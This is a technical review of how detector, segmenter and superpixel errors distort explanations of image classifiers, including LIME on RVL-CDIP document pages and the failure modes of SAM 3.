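# How detector and segmentation errors affect explanations of image classifiers

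## Where detectors and segmenters enter an explanation

An image classifier scores a picture against each label on a fixed list, such as a list of bird species. Explanation methods are meant to identify which parts or properties of the picture produced the score. Many of these methods rely on a second model, such as a detector or a segmenter. A detector draws boxes around objects and names them, and a segmenter assigns pixels to regions, with or without names. The classifier, the explanation method and any detector or segmenter they use make up an explanation pipeline. Errors by the detector or segmenter carry over into the explanation, where a reader can easily mistake them for facts about the classifier.

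Suppose a classifier labels a photograph of a bird on a branch "red-winged blackbird" (a black bird with a red patch on each shoulder). A detector or segmenter can help explain that label in three ways.

One use of a segmenter is to define the regions that an explanation method switches on and off. LIME, for instance, hides random sets of regions and fits a simple linear model to the classifier's scores. The segmentation determines which parts of the image can be scored separately. If a red patch and the leaf behind it share a region, LIME gives them one joint score, so the explanation can't show which of the two mattered.

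Detectors and segmenters also locate concepts, which are properties people can name, such as "red shoulder patch" or "striped wing". An explanation like "the red patch accounts for most of the score" requires marking where the patch is. People can do this by hand, but for thousands of images, researchers often use an open-vocabulary model, a detector or segmenter that searches for whatever a user names in words.

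A detector or segmenter can also supply the region used to judge a heatmap, an image that scores each pixel's influence on the classifier's output. In the pointing game, one of the tests that Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) used in *RISE*, a heatmap scores a hit if its highest point falls inside a box that people drew around the object. Other measures use the region share, the fraction of the heatmap's total score that falls inside a box or mask. Petsiuk and colleagues had doubts about this kind of test because a classifier may recognise cows by the grass around them, or a car by the road. A heatmap that correctly highlights the road then scores poorly because it misses the car. So even with a perfect box, the test only measures whether the heatmap matches the object.

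### Terms and measures

A mask is the set of pixels that a person or a model has assigned to an object, part or concept, such as all the pixels of the blackbird. A segmenter produces a machine mask, while a reference mask is one that people drew or checked and that serves as the standard.

We can compare a machine mask with a reference mask using three numbers. Suppose the reference mask of a bird has 10,000 pixels and the machine mask has 12,000, of which 9,000 fall inside the reference mask.

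- Intersection over union (IoU) divides the overlap by the combined area: 9,000 / 13,000, or 0.69.
- Precision is the fraction of the machine mask that is correct: 9,000 / 12,000, or 0.75.
- Recall is the fraction of the bird that the machine mask covers: 9,000 / 10,000, or 0.90.

Precision and recall also apply to whole objects. If photographs contain sixteen birds and a detector draws ten boxes, eight of them around birds, its precision is 0.8 and its recall is 0.5.

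Faithfulness is how well an explanation reflects what the classifier uses. If the classifier relies on the reeds in the background, a faithful heatmap highlights the reeds rather than the bird. Petsiuk and colleagues proposed two tests of faithfulness that need no mask. The deletion test removes pixels in order of their heatmap score, highest first, and tracks the probability of the label. If the probability of "red-winged blackbird" drops from 0.9 to 0.1 after the top 5% of pixels are removed, the heatmap highlighted something that mattered to the classifier. The insertion test starts from a blurred image and restores the highest-scored pixels first. With a good heatmap, the label's probability rises early. The score for each test is the area under its probability curve, where lower is better for deletion and higher is better for insertion.

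The insertion and deletion tests both depend on what replaces the missing pixels. An oval piece of an image on a blank canvas can make a classifier output "balloon", so Petsiuk and colleagues started insertion from a blurred image. For deletion they used a constant value, because a good classifier can often fill in small blurred areas from their surroundings. The same concern applies to methods that blank out a whole mask, because the grey area left by removing a bird still has the bird's outline.

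### The tools that recur

Superpixels are unlabelled patches of neighbouring pixels grouped by colour and position. Two common algorithms for making them are SLIC and Quickshift. SLIC starts from a grid of seed points and repeatedly assigns each pixel to the closest seed, measuring distance in colour and position together. The user sets the rough number of patches, which tend to be similar in size. Quickshift links each pixel to the nearest pixel in a denser part of the same colour-and-position space, then cuts the long links, so the number of patches varies with the picture and the settings.

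Grad-CAM makes a heatmap from the feature maps of a late layer in the classifier. It weights each map by the average gradient of the label's score with respect to that map, then adds the weighted maps together. It needs no segmenter, although people often evaluate its heatmaps by comparing them with masks.

Grounding DINO, by Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2023), takes an image and a text and returns boxes paired with phrases from the text. Liu, Zeng and colleagues noted that it produces false positives in some cases. The Segment Anything Model (SAM), which Kirillov, Mintun and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Segment Anything*, is designed to return a valid mask for any prompt, such as a point or a box, but it does not name what it outlines. Ren, Liu and colleagues (2024) combined the two in *Grounded SAM*, where Grounding DINO turns words into boxes and SAM turns the boxes into masks. The names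 in such a pipeline come entirely from the detector, so a tidy mask is not evidence that the name is correct. For example, if Grounding DINO draws a box for "nest" around a clump of leaves, SAM will produce a tidy mask of the leaves.

SAM 3, by Carion, Gustafson and colleagues (2025), detects and segments objects in one model. A user types a short noun phrase and gets a mask for every matching object. The developers' benchmark uses a single score for finding the concept and outlining it. SAM 3 scored 54.1, compared with 3.3 for a small Grounding DINO paired with SAM. People scored only 72.8, partly because annotators can reasonably disagree about what a phrase covers, such as whether "mirror" includes the frame.

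### Kinds of error and what they damage

The same mistake can ruin one kind of explanation and leave another untouched.

| Error | When the mask defines regions to switch | When it locates a concept | When it judges a heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed object | The bird has no region of its own, so its evidence goes to the background or drops out | The concept counts as absent | A good heatmap has nothing to match |
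| False detection | Usually little harm beyond an extra region | The concept gets credit in an image that lacks it | A good heatmap loses marks for ignoring an empty patch |
| Wrong name | No harm if the method ignores names | Evidence goes to the wrong concept | The test compares the heatmap with the wrong object |
| Merged or split region | Separate evidence shares one score, or one piece of evidence has several | A part takes credit for its neighbour, or only some of its own | Merging inflates the region share and splitting lowers it |
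| Shifted boundary | Evidence leaks into the next region | Slight for large objects, serious for thin parts | Slight for large objects, serious for thin parts |

Most of these rows have counterparts in TIDE, a toolbox by Bolya, Foley and colleagues (2020) for sorting detection and segmentation errors. *Evaluating Large Vision-language Models for Surgical Tool Detection* (2026) lists its six categories: a missed object, a detection on background, a wrong class, a poor location, a wrong class and poor location together, and a duplicate. IoU thresholds separate them, so a prediction with high overlap and the wrong class is a classification error, while one with middling overlap and the right class is a localisation error. TIDE has no category for merging, so one mask over two birds would typically be counted as a poorly located detection plus a missed bird. This understates the problem for an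 explanation that has to score the birds separately.

There is some direct evidence that different errors have different effects later in a pipeline, though it comes from outside the explanation of classifiers. *VIGIL* (2026) is a system that checks generated product images for mistakes, with SAM 3 as its first stage. Objects that SAM 3 missed caused later stages to overlook real omissions, while spurious detections caused false alarms about the background. The paper also compares SAM 3's boxes with hand-drawn ones in 97 images. In 45 of them (46%), at least one predicted box had the wrong label or matched no hand-drawn box at an IoU of 0.5.

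A small shift in a mask's position lowers IoU more for thin parts than for wide ones. Shifting a square 100 pixels wide by one pixel gives an IoU of 99/101, or 0.98, with its old position. Shifting a strip four pixels wide by one pixel across its width gives an IoU of 3/5, or 0.6. An error that has little effect on a mask of the whole blackbird can therefore ruin a mask of its leg.

Superpixels need separate treatment because a photograph has no correct set of them to compare against. An error here can only mean a mismatch between the superpixels and the regions that carry the evidence, which depends on the classifier as well as the picture. Superpixels the size of a wing suit a classifier that uses the whole wing, but the same superpixels fail for one that uses only the red patch. Petsiuk and colleagues criticized LIME on these grounds, saying that its superpixels may not capture the right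 regions.

### How current segmenters fail

The most detailed evidence comes from *TAG* (October 2026), in which Zhu, Sun and colleagues ran SAM 3 unmodified on three benchmarks with reference masks: ADE20K (indoor and outdoor scenes), Cityscapes (streets) and iSAID (aerial images). They used each benchmark's class names as prompts. They treated each connected patch of one class in the reference annotation as an object, and counted it as failed when fewer than half of its pixels received the correct label.

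| Benchmark | Objects | Failed | Mean share of pixels mislabelled in a failed object | Median IoU of recognised objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADE20K | 40,740 | 40% | 93.6% | 0.78 |
| Cityscapes | 46,490 | 41% | 94.5% | 0.72 |
| iSAID | 229,354 | 57% | 98.5% | 0.70 |

By definition, more than half of a failed object is mislabelled. The observed proportions are far higher, and in many failed objects a single wrong label, or "background", covers most of the area. SAM 3 mostly mislabels whole objects and produces little of the scattered pixel noise of older segmenters. In one image, it outlined a cushion with an IoU of 93.2% but labelled it "pillow". In another, its confidence in a vehicle fell below the cut-off, so the entire vehicle became background.

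Zhu and colleagues then tested how much of SAM 3's error came from naming regions wrongly. They kept the outlines of its predicted regions and gave each region the name that most of its pixels have in the reference annotation. This raised mean IoU on ADE20K by 47.2 points, from 37.5% for the unmodified model. When they instead combined perfect outlines with SAM 3's own scores for names, accuracy on ADE20K fell. The renaming test overstates the gain from correct names, since it also turns false detections into background, but the gain is so large that naming is very likely the main weakness.

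Even recognised objects are outlined imperfectly, with a median IoU of 0.70 to 0.78, which is usable for a bird but doubtful for a feather. Counting connected patches also hides one kind of error, because two touching cars count as a single object and a mask that merges them is not penalised. Some of the wrong names are only differences in vocabulary. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the prompt "cushion" with "pillow" on a dozen test images, the IoU for cushions rose from 7.5% to 49.1%.

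SAM 3's design helps explain the vanished objects. It computes one presence score for the whole image, which estimates whether the named concept appears anywhere, and multiplies every candidate object's score by it. A low presence score therefore removes all the candidates at once. Wu, Liu and Zhen (2026) found in *SAM 3 Sees More Than It Detects* that wording alone can cause this. On a test set of transparent objects, SAM 3 returned a detection for "glass" in 93% of images and for "see-through object" in 1%. An internal map that the model computes before applying the presence score located the objects almost equally well for both phrases, with IoUs of 0.88 and 0.84. A researcher who uses named concepts to explain a classifier could conclude that a concept never occurs with a certain label, when SAM 3 missed it only because of the phrase used.

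A segmenter can also make the opposite error and return a good mask for a concept that isn't in the image. In *From Pixels to Concepts*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) edited photographs so that an object kept its place and shape but suggested a wrong name, such as a suitcase with a giraffe's pattern or a dove remade as crystal. Given the misleading name, SAM 3 returned a mask in 21.2% of cases, and nearly all of those masks lay on the edited object. The rate was 66.3% when the edit changed the object's material. Grounded SAM 2, which pairs a text-prompted detector with SAM's successor, accepted 94.5% of the misleading names. Because the images were designed to mislead, these rates are a poor guide to how often the error happens in ordinary photographs, but they do show that a clean mask is weak evidence that the named concept is present.

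Thin structures are the exception to the whole-object pattern. In *CoRe-SAM3*, Liu, Zhao and Chen (2026) prompted SAM 3 with "crack" on five sets of images of cracked surfaces. The model generally found the cracks, but it missed fine branches, got edges wrong, and marked joints and scratches as cracks. Its average IoU was 62.3%. Masks of stripes, stems or thin layers of tissue will probably also have local errors like these.

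### Three separate questions

The cases below assess the mask, the classifier and the explanation separately, because any one of them can be wrong while the other two are right. A mask is right if it covers the object its label names. A classifier is right if it gives the correct label, whatever cue it used. An explanation is right if it is faithful to the classifier.

Only the mask is wrong when the classifier names the blackbird correctly, the heatmap correctly highlights the red patch, and the segmenter has suppressed the bird. The region share is then zero, and the heatmap looks worthless. Reference masks can cause a milder version of this problem. *Taming SAM3 in the Wild* (Pei, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports cases where machine masks followed the edges of objects more closely than the benchmark's annotations did, so a low IoU doesn't always mean the machine mask is poor.

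Petsiuk and colleagues give an example in which only the classifier fails. For a photograph of two birds, a standard classifier gave "bird" a probability of 100% and "person" 39%. Their heatmap for "person" put most of the evidence on the bird on the left, and an accurate mask of that bird would have confirmed the location. The heatmap exposed a confusion in the classifier, and anyone who marked it down for highlighting a bird would have discarded that finding.

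A wrong explanation is hardest to notice when the label is correct and the mask is accurate. Suppose the classifier recognises red-winged blackbirds by the reeds they perch among. The reeds are a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the data but is not what the label means. If the heatmap still highlights the bird, its region share is close to 1 and the explanation passes every visible check. The deletion test would reveal the error, because removing the bird's pixels would barely change the label's probability.

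## Superpixels that hid a shortcut in document classification

RVL-CDIP, the usual benchmark for document classifiers, is a collection of 400,000 greyscale page images in 16 categories, such as letter, invoice and budget. Its pages come from lawsuits against American tobacco companies, and most pages carry an identification code. The code helps predict the label, so a classifier can use it as a shortcut. Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026) found in *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* that LIME often hid this shortcut when its regions were superpixels and revealed it when they were boxes around text.

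### How LIME works

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME to explain single predictions of any classifier without looking inside it. For an image, the steps are:

1. Split the image into d regions.
2. Make many copies of the image, each with a random subset of the regions masked. A list z of ones and zeros records which regions are visible (1) and which are masked (0).
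3. Run the classifier on each copy and record p, the probability it gives to the label.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts p from z, counting a copy for more if it is closer to the original.
5. Read off one coefficient per region. A large positive coefficient means that the probability tends to be higher when the region is visible.

The fourth step finds the coefficients w that minimise

Σ π(z) · (p − w₀ − Σⱼ wⱼzⱼ)²

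where the outer sum runs over the copies and the inner sum over the regions. The factor π(z) is the weight of a copy. Telnoff and colleagues used exp(−√m) for a copy with m masked regions, so a copy with 4 masked regions has a weight of 0.14 and one with 25 has a weight of 0.007. Many versions of LIME add a penalty that keeps the linear model simple, but Telnoff and colleagues left it out.

The user must also choose what replaces a masked region. The usual default is the region's average colour. Telnoff and colleagues used black, which removes the text but also adds a dark patch to a white page.

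In *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, Garreau and Mardaoui (2021) worked out the values that the coefficients approach as the number of copies grows. If all copies have equal weight, a region's coefficient is the classifier's average score when the region is visible minus its average score when the region is masked. In both averages, the other regions are masked at random. With 100 regions, nearly every copy has between 35 and 65 of them masked, so LIME mostly describes how the classifier behaves on heavily masked images. Weighting the copies doesn't change this much, since a copy with 40 masked regions gets only about twice the weight of one with 50.

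### Why the segmentation changes the answer

Suppose a classifier gives "invoice" a probability of 0.9 when the whole code is visible and 0.2 when any of it is masked, whatever else is on the page. If the code has its own region, that region's coefficient is 0.7.

Suppose a boundary between two superpixels runs through the code. When the first superpixel is visible, the second is visible only half the time, so the average score is 0.55. When the first is masked, the score is 0.2. Each superpixel therefore gets a coefficient of 0.35. If the code is spread over four superpixels, each gets 0.09, and an unrelated part of the page could easily outrank them all. Garreau and Mardaoui proved the general rule for a classifier that responds only to a complete shape. If the shape is split across p regions, each gets about 1/2^(p−1) of the full weight, even if one of them contains only a sliver of the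 shape.

Garreau and Mardaoui showed that, for a linear classifier, a region's coefficient is the sum of its pixels' contributions. Merging the code with blank paper in one superpixel would therefore leave its score unchanged, unlike splitting it. The score would drop only if something else in the superpixel counted against the label. Neural networks aren't linear, and with black masking even blank paper isn't neutral, but splitting is still the more obvious way for a code to lose its rank.

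A coefficient gives the average effect of showing one region while a particular set of other regions is variously shown or masked. Redrawing the regions changes both the region being tested and the others around it, so coefficients from different segmentations measure different effects in the same classifier. A segmentation can also have no region that corresponds to the evidence the classifier uses. Ribeiro and colleagues gave the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", a behavior that no set of visible and masked superpixels can explain.

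*Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME* (Schallner, Rabold and colleagues, 2019) showed that the choice of superpixels matters when explaining a malaria classifier on images of blood cells. The researchers compared LIME's top-ranked superpixel with the area that people had marked as relevant. The mean IoU was 0.52 with default Quickshift and 0.98 with another algorithm, Compact-Watershed. However, they had tuned every method except default Quickshift to maximise this overlap, and a tuned Quickshift reached 0.89. The overlap also measures agreement with people rather than how faithfully the explanation reflects the classifier.

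### Do classifiers use the codes?

The codes record a page's place in the original archive, and pages of the same type tend to sit near each other. Larson and colleagues reported in ACM's *DocEng '25* (2025) that simple models could classify about 40% of RVL-CDIP pages correctly from features of the codes alone, compared with about 6% by guessing. Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, raised the accuracy to 69% and found codes on 92% of the pages.

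These results show that the codes predict the label, but a classifier might not use them. Larson and Leach tested this by training a detector to find the codes, painting them white and running the classifiers again. The accuracy of a ResNet-50, the type of network that Telnoff and colleagues explained, fell from 90.9% to 87.7%. Donut, a model built for documents, fell from 95.2% to 84.2%, while another document model lost less than one percentage point. Four general-purpose models that had never trained on RVL-CDIP became slightly more accurate, so erasing the codes had not made the pages harder to classify in general. A ResNet-50 trained on pages without codes reached 90.2%, so most of the original loss came from the network's learned reliance on the codes and not from missing information.

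Without the codes, image classifiers lost 11.6 to 18.3 points on pages whose content did not clearly support their label, compared with 2.2 to 3.6 points on the rest.

A drop in accuracy understates how often a classifier uses the codes, because a prediction that relies on a code can still be correct without it. Telnoff and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Saifullah and colleagues, which found that reliance on the codes affected 25% to 50% of predictions and that standard LIME was too coarse to reveal the problem.

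### Nine ways to divide a page

Telnoff and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on the full RVL-CDIP training set. They then explained its predictions on test pages from the invoice, budget and form categories, which have similar layouts and were often confused by the classifier. They ran LIME with 100 to 8,000 masked copies.

The study compared two superpixel algorithms, Quickshift and SLIC, with a plain 4×4 grid that ignores the page's content and with regions based on optical character recognition (OCR), software that finds and reads text. The OCR software draws a box around each piece of text. In the setting "text boxes only", these boxes are the only regions. The other OCR settings keep the boxes whole and divide the rest of the page with a grid. The coarsest grid has a single cell, so everything outside the boxes forms one background region.

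To measure consistency, Telnoff and colleagues ran LIME repeatedly on the same page with fresh random copies and computed the rank correlation between the results. A correlation of 1 means the regions ranked in the same order every time. R² is the proportion of the variation in the classifier's score that the linear model accounts for. The insertion and deletion tests follow Petsiuk and colleagues, but restore or remove whole regions instead of pixels.

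| Regions | Consistency | R² | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quickshift | 0.432 | 0.389 | 0.080 | 0.073 |
| SLIC | 0.792 | 0.218 | 0.374 | 0.089 |
| Text boxes only | 0.933 | 0.557 | 0.764 | 0.031 |
| Plain 4×4 grid | 0.975 | 0.508 | 0.589 | 0.126 |
| Text boxes + one background region | 0.875 | 0.571 | 0.179 | 0.359 |
| Text boxes + 4×4 grid | 0.843 | 0.328 | 0.522 | 0.133 |
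| Text boxes + 10×10 grid | 0.763 | 0.244 | 0.389 | 0.084 |
| Text boxes + 20×10 grid | 0.688 | 0.266 | 0.304 | 0.086 |
| Text boxes + 30×10 grid | 0.615 | 0.285 | 0.266 | 0.090 |

Text boxes alone scored best on both insertion and deletion, although their insertion score varied widely (±0.30). The paper's discussion reports a deletion score of 0.389 for the plain grid and concludes that coarse cells mix useful evidence with background. The results table lists 0.126 instead, which is still worse than SLIC but supports that conclusion much less strongly.

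Quickshift's two scores are oddly close. The classifier's probability averaged about 0.08 as regions were restored and about 0.07 as they were removed. Almost any page with a fair amount of black on it seems to get a low probability, whichever regions are black. If so, a low deletion score is easy to get and is weak evidence that the ranking is good. Removing regions in random order would show how much of the drop comes from the black patches alone, but Telnoff and colleagues report no such baseline.

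### The code that SLIC ranked 39th

Ribeiro and colleagues argued in 2016 that explanations would expose leaks of this kind. Their example was a medical dataset in which the patient's ID number predicted the outcome. Someone would notice the problem when an explanation listed the ID among the reasons. In a table, the ID has its own column, but on a scanned page it gets its own score only if a region isolates it. They also tested explanations of a photo classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow. After seeing LIME's explanations, 25 of 27 people mentioned snow as a possible cue, up from 12. Snow can fill whole superpixels, unlike a code that takes up a tiny part of the page.

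Telnoff and colleagues checked 60 pages by hand. With text boxes only, LIME ranked the code as the most important region on 15 of them. In the SLIC explanations for those 15 pages, the code was among the top five superpixels on 5 pages. On the other 10, its average rank was about 39 and its lowest was 71. An analyst who looks only at the highlighted regions, as most LIME users do, would have missed the code on those 10 pages.

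A random ordering of 77 regions would also give the code an average rank of 39. If the pages had roughly that many superpixels, SLIC's ranking may have been no better than chance on those 10 pages. Over all 15 pages it did better than chance, since a random ordering would put the code in the top five on about one page.

Telnoff and colleagues think SLIC's superpixels were so coarse that they merged the code with the surrounding background, which diluted its score. Garreau and Mardaoui's analysis implies that blank surroundings wouldn't dilute the score if the classifier were linear. The code could instead have ranked lower because a superpixel boundary cut through it, because the surrounding text counted against the label, or because half of each copy was black and the classifier failed whether or not the code was visible. Telnoff and colleagues show a page where SLIC split the code across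 several superpixels, but the code still received noticeable weight there. Their data aren't enough to identify the main cause.

The comparison favours text boxes because the 15 pages were chosen from those where the text-box explanation ranked the code first. The paper doesn't report how often SLIC ranked the code highly when text boxes did not. If two methods are equally good but noisy, pages picked for an extreme result from one will tend to look less extreme with the other. Noise is unlikely to explain the whole difference, because the text-box rankings were very repeatable. They could still have a repeatable bias, for instance if the classifier reacts to a black bar in a margin that is normally white.

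Other evidence makes it likely that many of the 15 are real. The proportion, 25%, is at the bottom of the range that Telnoff and colleagues cite from Saifullah and colleagues, and Larson and Leach showed that a ResNet-50 loses accuracy without the codes. But with only 60 pages, the statistical uncertainty runs from about 16% to 37%, even if the pages were a random sample. Telnoff and colleagues may already have better evidence, because the first step of the deletion test blacks out exactly the code on each of these 15 pages. The change in probability at that step measures the code's effect directly, but they report only averages over all pages.

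### A stable explanation can still be wrong

The plain 4×4 grid gave the most consistent explanations, with a score of 0.975. The grid doesn't depend on what is on the page, so one cell might contain a logo, half a table and the code. High consistency means that LIME would rank the cells in nearly the same order if it ran again. The cells may still fail to separate the evidence, and the order may still be wrong. A method that always ranked regions from top left to bottom right would have a perfect consistency of 1 without running the classifier.

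Much of the variation in consistency probably comes from the number of regions. With more regions, LIME has to estimate more coefficients from the same set of copies. Garreau and Mardaoui proved that the number of copies sufficient for a given accuracy grows with the seventh power of the number of regions, so doubling the regions multiplies it by 128. LIME usually needs far fewer copies than this worst-case guarantee, but Telnoff and colleagues also found lower consistency with more regions. When they kept the text boxes fixed and cut the background into ever smaller cells, consistency fell steadily from 0.875 to 0.615. With a 10×10 grid in the background, text boxes were less consistent than SLIC.

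Rank correlation exaggerates this effect because it includes every region. Hundreds of blank cells have coefficients near zero, so their order is random, which lowers the consistency score even if the top region never changes. One could test whether alignment with the text matters by itself by comparing text boxes against an equal number of superpixels on each page, or the 4×4 grid against 16 superpixels. Telnoff and colleagues report neither comparison.

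R² isn't a reliable guide to correctness either. Text boxes with one background region had the highest R² in the table (0.571) and by far the worst deletion score. Quickshift had a higher R² than SLIC and a much lower insertion score. Overfitting may also have inflated some of these values. An unpenalised regression with 300 regions and 1,000 copies has an expected R² of about 0.3 on pure noise if it is scored on the same copies used to fit it. Overfitting could therefore explain why R² rose slightly as the background grid went from 10×10 to 30×10 while consistency and insertion got worse.

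### What happens outside the text boxes

The biggest change in the table comes from turning everything outside the text boxes into one extra region, with the boxes themselves unchanged. This cut insertion from 0.764 to 0.179 and raised deletion from 0.031 to 0.359. Telnoff and colleagues never say what "text boxes only" does with the pixels outside the boxes, which belong to no region.

The pixels outside the text boxes most likely stay visible in every copy. The insertion test then starts from a white page with black bars over the text, so the margins, ruled lines and general layout are already visible. With SLIC or a full grid, it starts from a completely black page. If the classifier does badly on mostly black pages, as Quickshift's scores suggest, text boxes have a large advantage that is unrelated to how well they divide up the evidence. If the outside pixels were instead always black,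 the classifier would have scored very well on pages that were black everywhere except the text, which seems less plausible.

The size of the background region may also contribute. It covers most of a typical page, so if the insertion and deletion curves are plotted against the fraction of pixels changed, the single step that changes the background takes up most of each curve.

A fairer comparison uses only settings in which every pixel belongs to a region. Text boxes combined with a 4×4 grid did better than SLIC on insertion (0.522 to 0.374) but worse on deletion (0.133 to 0.089). The plain 4×4 grid did slightly better than the combination on both tests. The claim that regions built around text give more faithful explanations therefore depends largely on the one setting whose treatment of the background is unclear. The result about the codes depends less on how the background is treated,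 because a box that fits the code isolates it whatever happens to the rest of the page.

### When OCR misses the code

If the OCR software doesn't draw a box around the code, LIME using only text boxes has no region for it. Assuming that pixels outside the boxes stay visible, the code appears in every copy. The classifier in the earlier example would return 0.9 each time, and every coefficient would be zero. A real classifier also responds a little to other things on the page, so headings and totals would rank highest. The explanation would look sensible even though the prediction depends on the code, and repeated runs might well agree on it. Superpixels can't fail in this way because they cover the whole page.

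The count of 15 pages leaves out any page where the classifier relied on a code that the OCR software missed, because a page could qualify only if the software had boxed the code.

Telnoff and colleagues don't report how many codes their OCR software found. A detector that Larson and Leach trained on 8,000 pages solely to find these codes found 96.8% of them, and general OCR software could do worse. Larson and Leach also compared two other OCR programs, Amazon's Textract and the open-source Tesseract. In the three categories in question, the typical overlap between the words the programs returned was 45% for invoices, 46% for budgets and 61% for forms, compared with 87% for letters. Textract returned an average of 132 words per invoice and Tesseract 100. These figures suggest that a different OCR program could produce noticeably different regions, and so a different explanation of the same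 prediction, though they are only weak evidence because a misread code still gets a box.

Drawing the regions by hand has a similar weakness. Hryniewska, Grudzień and Biecek (2021) built *LIMEcraft*, which lets users outline regions before running LIME, and warned that people won't mark something they don't expect to matter. Someone outlining parts of an invoice would probably mark the total and the address but not the code in the margin. OCR has an advantage here because it boxes text whether or not anyone thinks it matters.

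Putting a grid behind the text boxes partly fixes the problem. A missed code then falls into a grid cell and contributes to that cell's score, although consistency drops as the cells get smaller. The code's effect can also be tested directly, without segmenting the page. Larson and Leach released their detector and the code locations it found, so one could paint only the code white on each of the 60 pages and record the change in the classifier's probability. This takes two classifier runs per page and would also cover the pages where text boxes ranked the code low. It wouldn't show which segmentation ranks the rest of the page correctly, because that requires a network whose true evidence is known in advance.

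## Segmentation choices tested against a known answer

For almost every trained classifier, nobody knows what evidence its predictions actually depend on. Training adjusts a network's weights until it outputs the right labels, and very different sets of cues can produce those labels.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AttributionLab*, trained a network on two images, one per class. The first image had a rectangle in the centre and a smaller one near the top left edge. The second had a round shape in the centre and another near the lower right edge. The network labelled both images correctly. It still did so when shown only the edge shapes, but it did no better than guessing when shown only the central shapes. A researcher who assumed that the network used the central shapes would have rejected a heatmap for not highlighting them, even though the network did not use them.

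### A network with weights set by hand

Zhang and colleagues avoided the difficulty by setting the network's weights themselves. Each of their images has four patches (triangles, squares or circles) in different colours on a nearly black background, and the network has to identify the colour with the most pixels. Inside a patch, each pixel has a 50% chance of taking the patch's colour and otherwise matches the background, so the patches look speckled.

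The first layers of the network output 1 wherever a pixel's red, green and blue values all match a target colour, and 0 elsewhere. Later layers add up the ones for each colour, and a final step turns the four totals into probabilities. Every pixel of the winning colour therefore counts equally in favour of the prediction, every pixel of the other three colours counts against it, and background pixels have no effect. The known answer g for these pixels is +1, −1 and 0 respectively.

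To score a heatmap, Zhang and colleagues rescaled its values a to lie between −1 and 1 and computed

precision = Σ|a·g| / Σ|a|

recall = Σ|a·g| / Σ|g|

where the sums run over all pixels. Precision is the share of the heatmap's total score that falls on relevant pixels. The F1 score combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and γ is the pass mark for F1. An explanation method fails at γ if its F1 falls below γ for even one network of the kind it is supposed to explain. Passing is weaker evidence, since another network might still expose a fault.

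Zhang and colleagues ran LIME on this network using regions from SAM and from two superpixel algorithms, Quickshift and Felzenszwalb. Felzenszwalb merges neighbouring areas when the difference between them is small compared with the variation inside them. LIME failed at γ = 0.5 with Felzenszwalb regions and at γ = 0.6 with Quickshift regions, but passed at both levels with SAM regions.

The speckles limit these scores because about half the pixels in a patch are background. A region that outlines the patch perfectly has a precision of about 0.5, so even with a recall of 1, its F1 can't exceed about 0.67. SAM passes at a threshold of 0.6, which is close to the best that whole-patch regions can achieve, since even perfect outlines would fail at 0.7.

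The test shows that segmentation alone can determine whether LIME gives an acceptable answer, because the network and the images stayed the same. It is much weaker evidence of how well SAM would do on photographs. The patches are simple shapes that never touch, which suits a model trained to outline objects, while the speckles probably confuse algorithms that group pixels by colour. More importantly, the evidence is spread evenly over each patch, whereas a classifier of photographs might use a beak, a texture that several objects share, or the background. Zhang and colleagues also tried SAM regions on two networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and found the heatmaps less noisy and closer to human perception. There was no known answer for those networks, so they compared the heatmaps by how they looked.

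*ShapBPT* (Rashid, Amparore and colleagues, 2026) replaced the network with a formula so that the correct explanation of a photograph would be known. For 574 ImageNet photographs with reference masks, the score was the fraction of the object's pixels left visible. The paper's own method, which builds regions by colour and shape, located the objects with far fewer evaluations than a method that repeatedly cuts the image into smaller rectangles. The images are realistic, but the formula again treats the whole object as the evidence.

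### Three hundred pipelines on photographs

Pihlgren and Främling (2024), in *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality*, studied ordinary trained classifiers, which have no known correct explanation to test against. They built over 300 pipelines from interchangeable parts and used each one to explain the predictions of AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50 on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, one from each class.

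They scored the explanations with Symmetric Relevance Gain (SRG), which covers up an image in two opposite orders, one starting with the pixels that the explanation ranks as least influential and the other with the most influential. In each order, the classifier classifies ten versions of the image, from fully visible to fully covered. SRG is the average probability of the original label when the least influential pixels are covered first, minus the average when the most influential are covered first. If these averages are 0.45 and 0.25, SRG is 0.20, or 20%.

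The two orders correspond to the insertion and deletion tests. Subtracting one result from the other provides the baseline that the document study lacked, because a random ranking then scores zero on average, no matter how badly the covered patches disturb the classifier.

Pihlgren and Främling compared a 7×7 grid with SLIC set to 49 superpixels, so both had about the same number of regions. They also compared one score per region with smoothed scores, where each pixel gets a weighted average of the scores of the regions around it. The table gives the average SRG, in per cent, for four formulas that turn the classifier's outputs into scores. LIME and SHAP fit linear models with different weights, RISE averages the output when a region is visible, and PDA measures how far the average output falls when a region is hidden.

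| Regions and scores | PDA | LIME | SHAP | RISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, one score per region | 14.9 | 15.0 | 14.6 | 15.8 |
| Grid, smoothed pixel scores | 16.5 | 16.8 | 16.7 | 17.8 |
| SLIC, one score per region | 17.1 | 17.4 | 17.5 | 18.0 |
| SLIC, smoothed pixel scores | 17.6 | 18.2 | 18.3 | 18.8 |

With one score per region, switching from the grid to SLIC added 2.2 to 2.9 points. Smoothing added 1.6 to 2.1 points on the grid but only 0.5 to 0.8 on SLIC. Within a row, the choice of formula never changed the result by more than 1.3 points. Some of the benefit of smoothing may come from the test itself, because SRG covers a region's pixels in an arbitrary order when they all have the same score, and smoothing gives them an order.

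Sampling (which regions are hidden in each copy of the image, and how many copies are used) mattered more than any of these choices. With LIME's formula and random sampling, average SRG was 6.8% with 50 copies, 24.1% with 400, and 25.8% with the full 4,000 or 8,000. An alternative scheme that starts with almost fully visible or almost fully hidden copies reached only 18.2% at the largest size. The formula also mattered when there were few copies. With 50 random copies, PDA and RISE scored 16.0%, more than twice LIME's score. LIME probably overfitted because it had about as many regions as copies.

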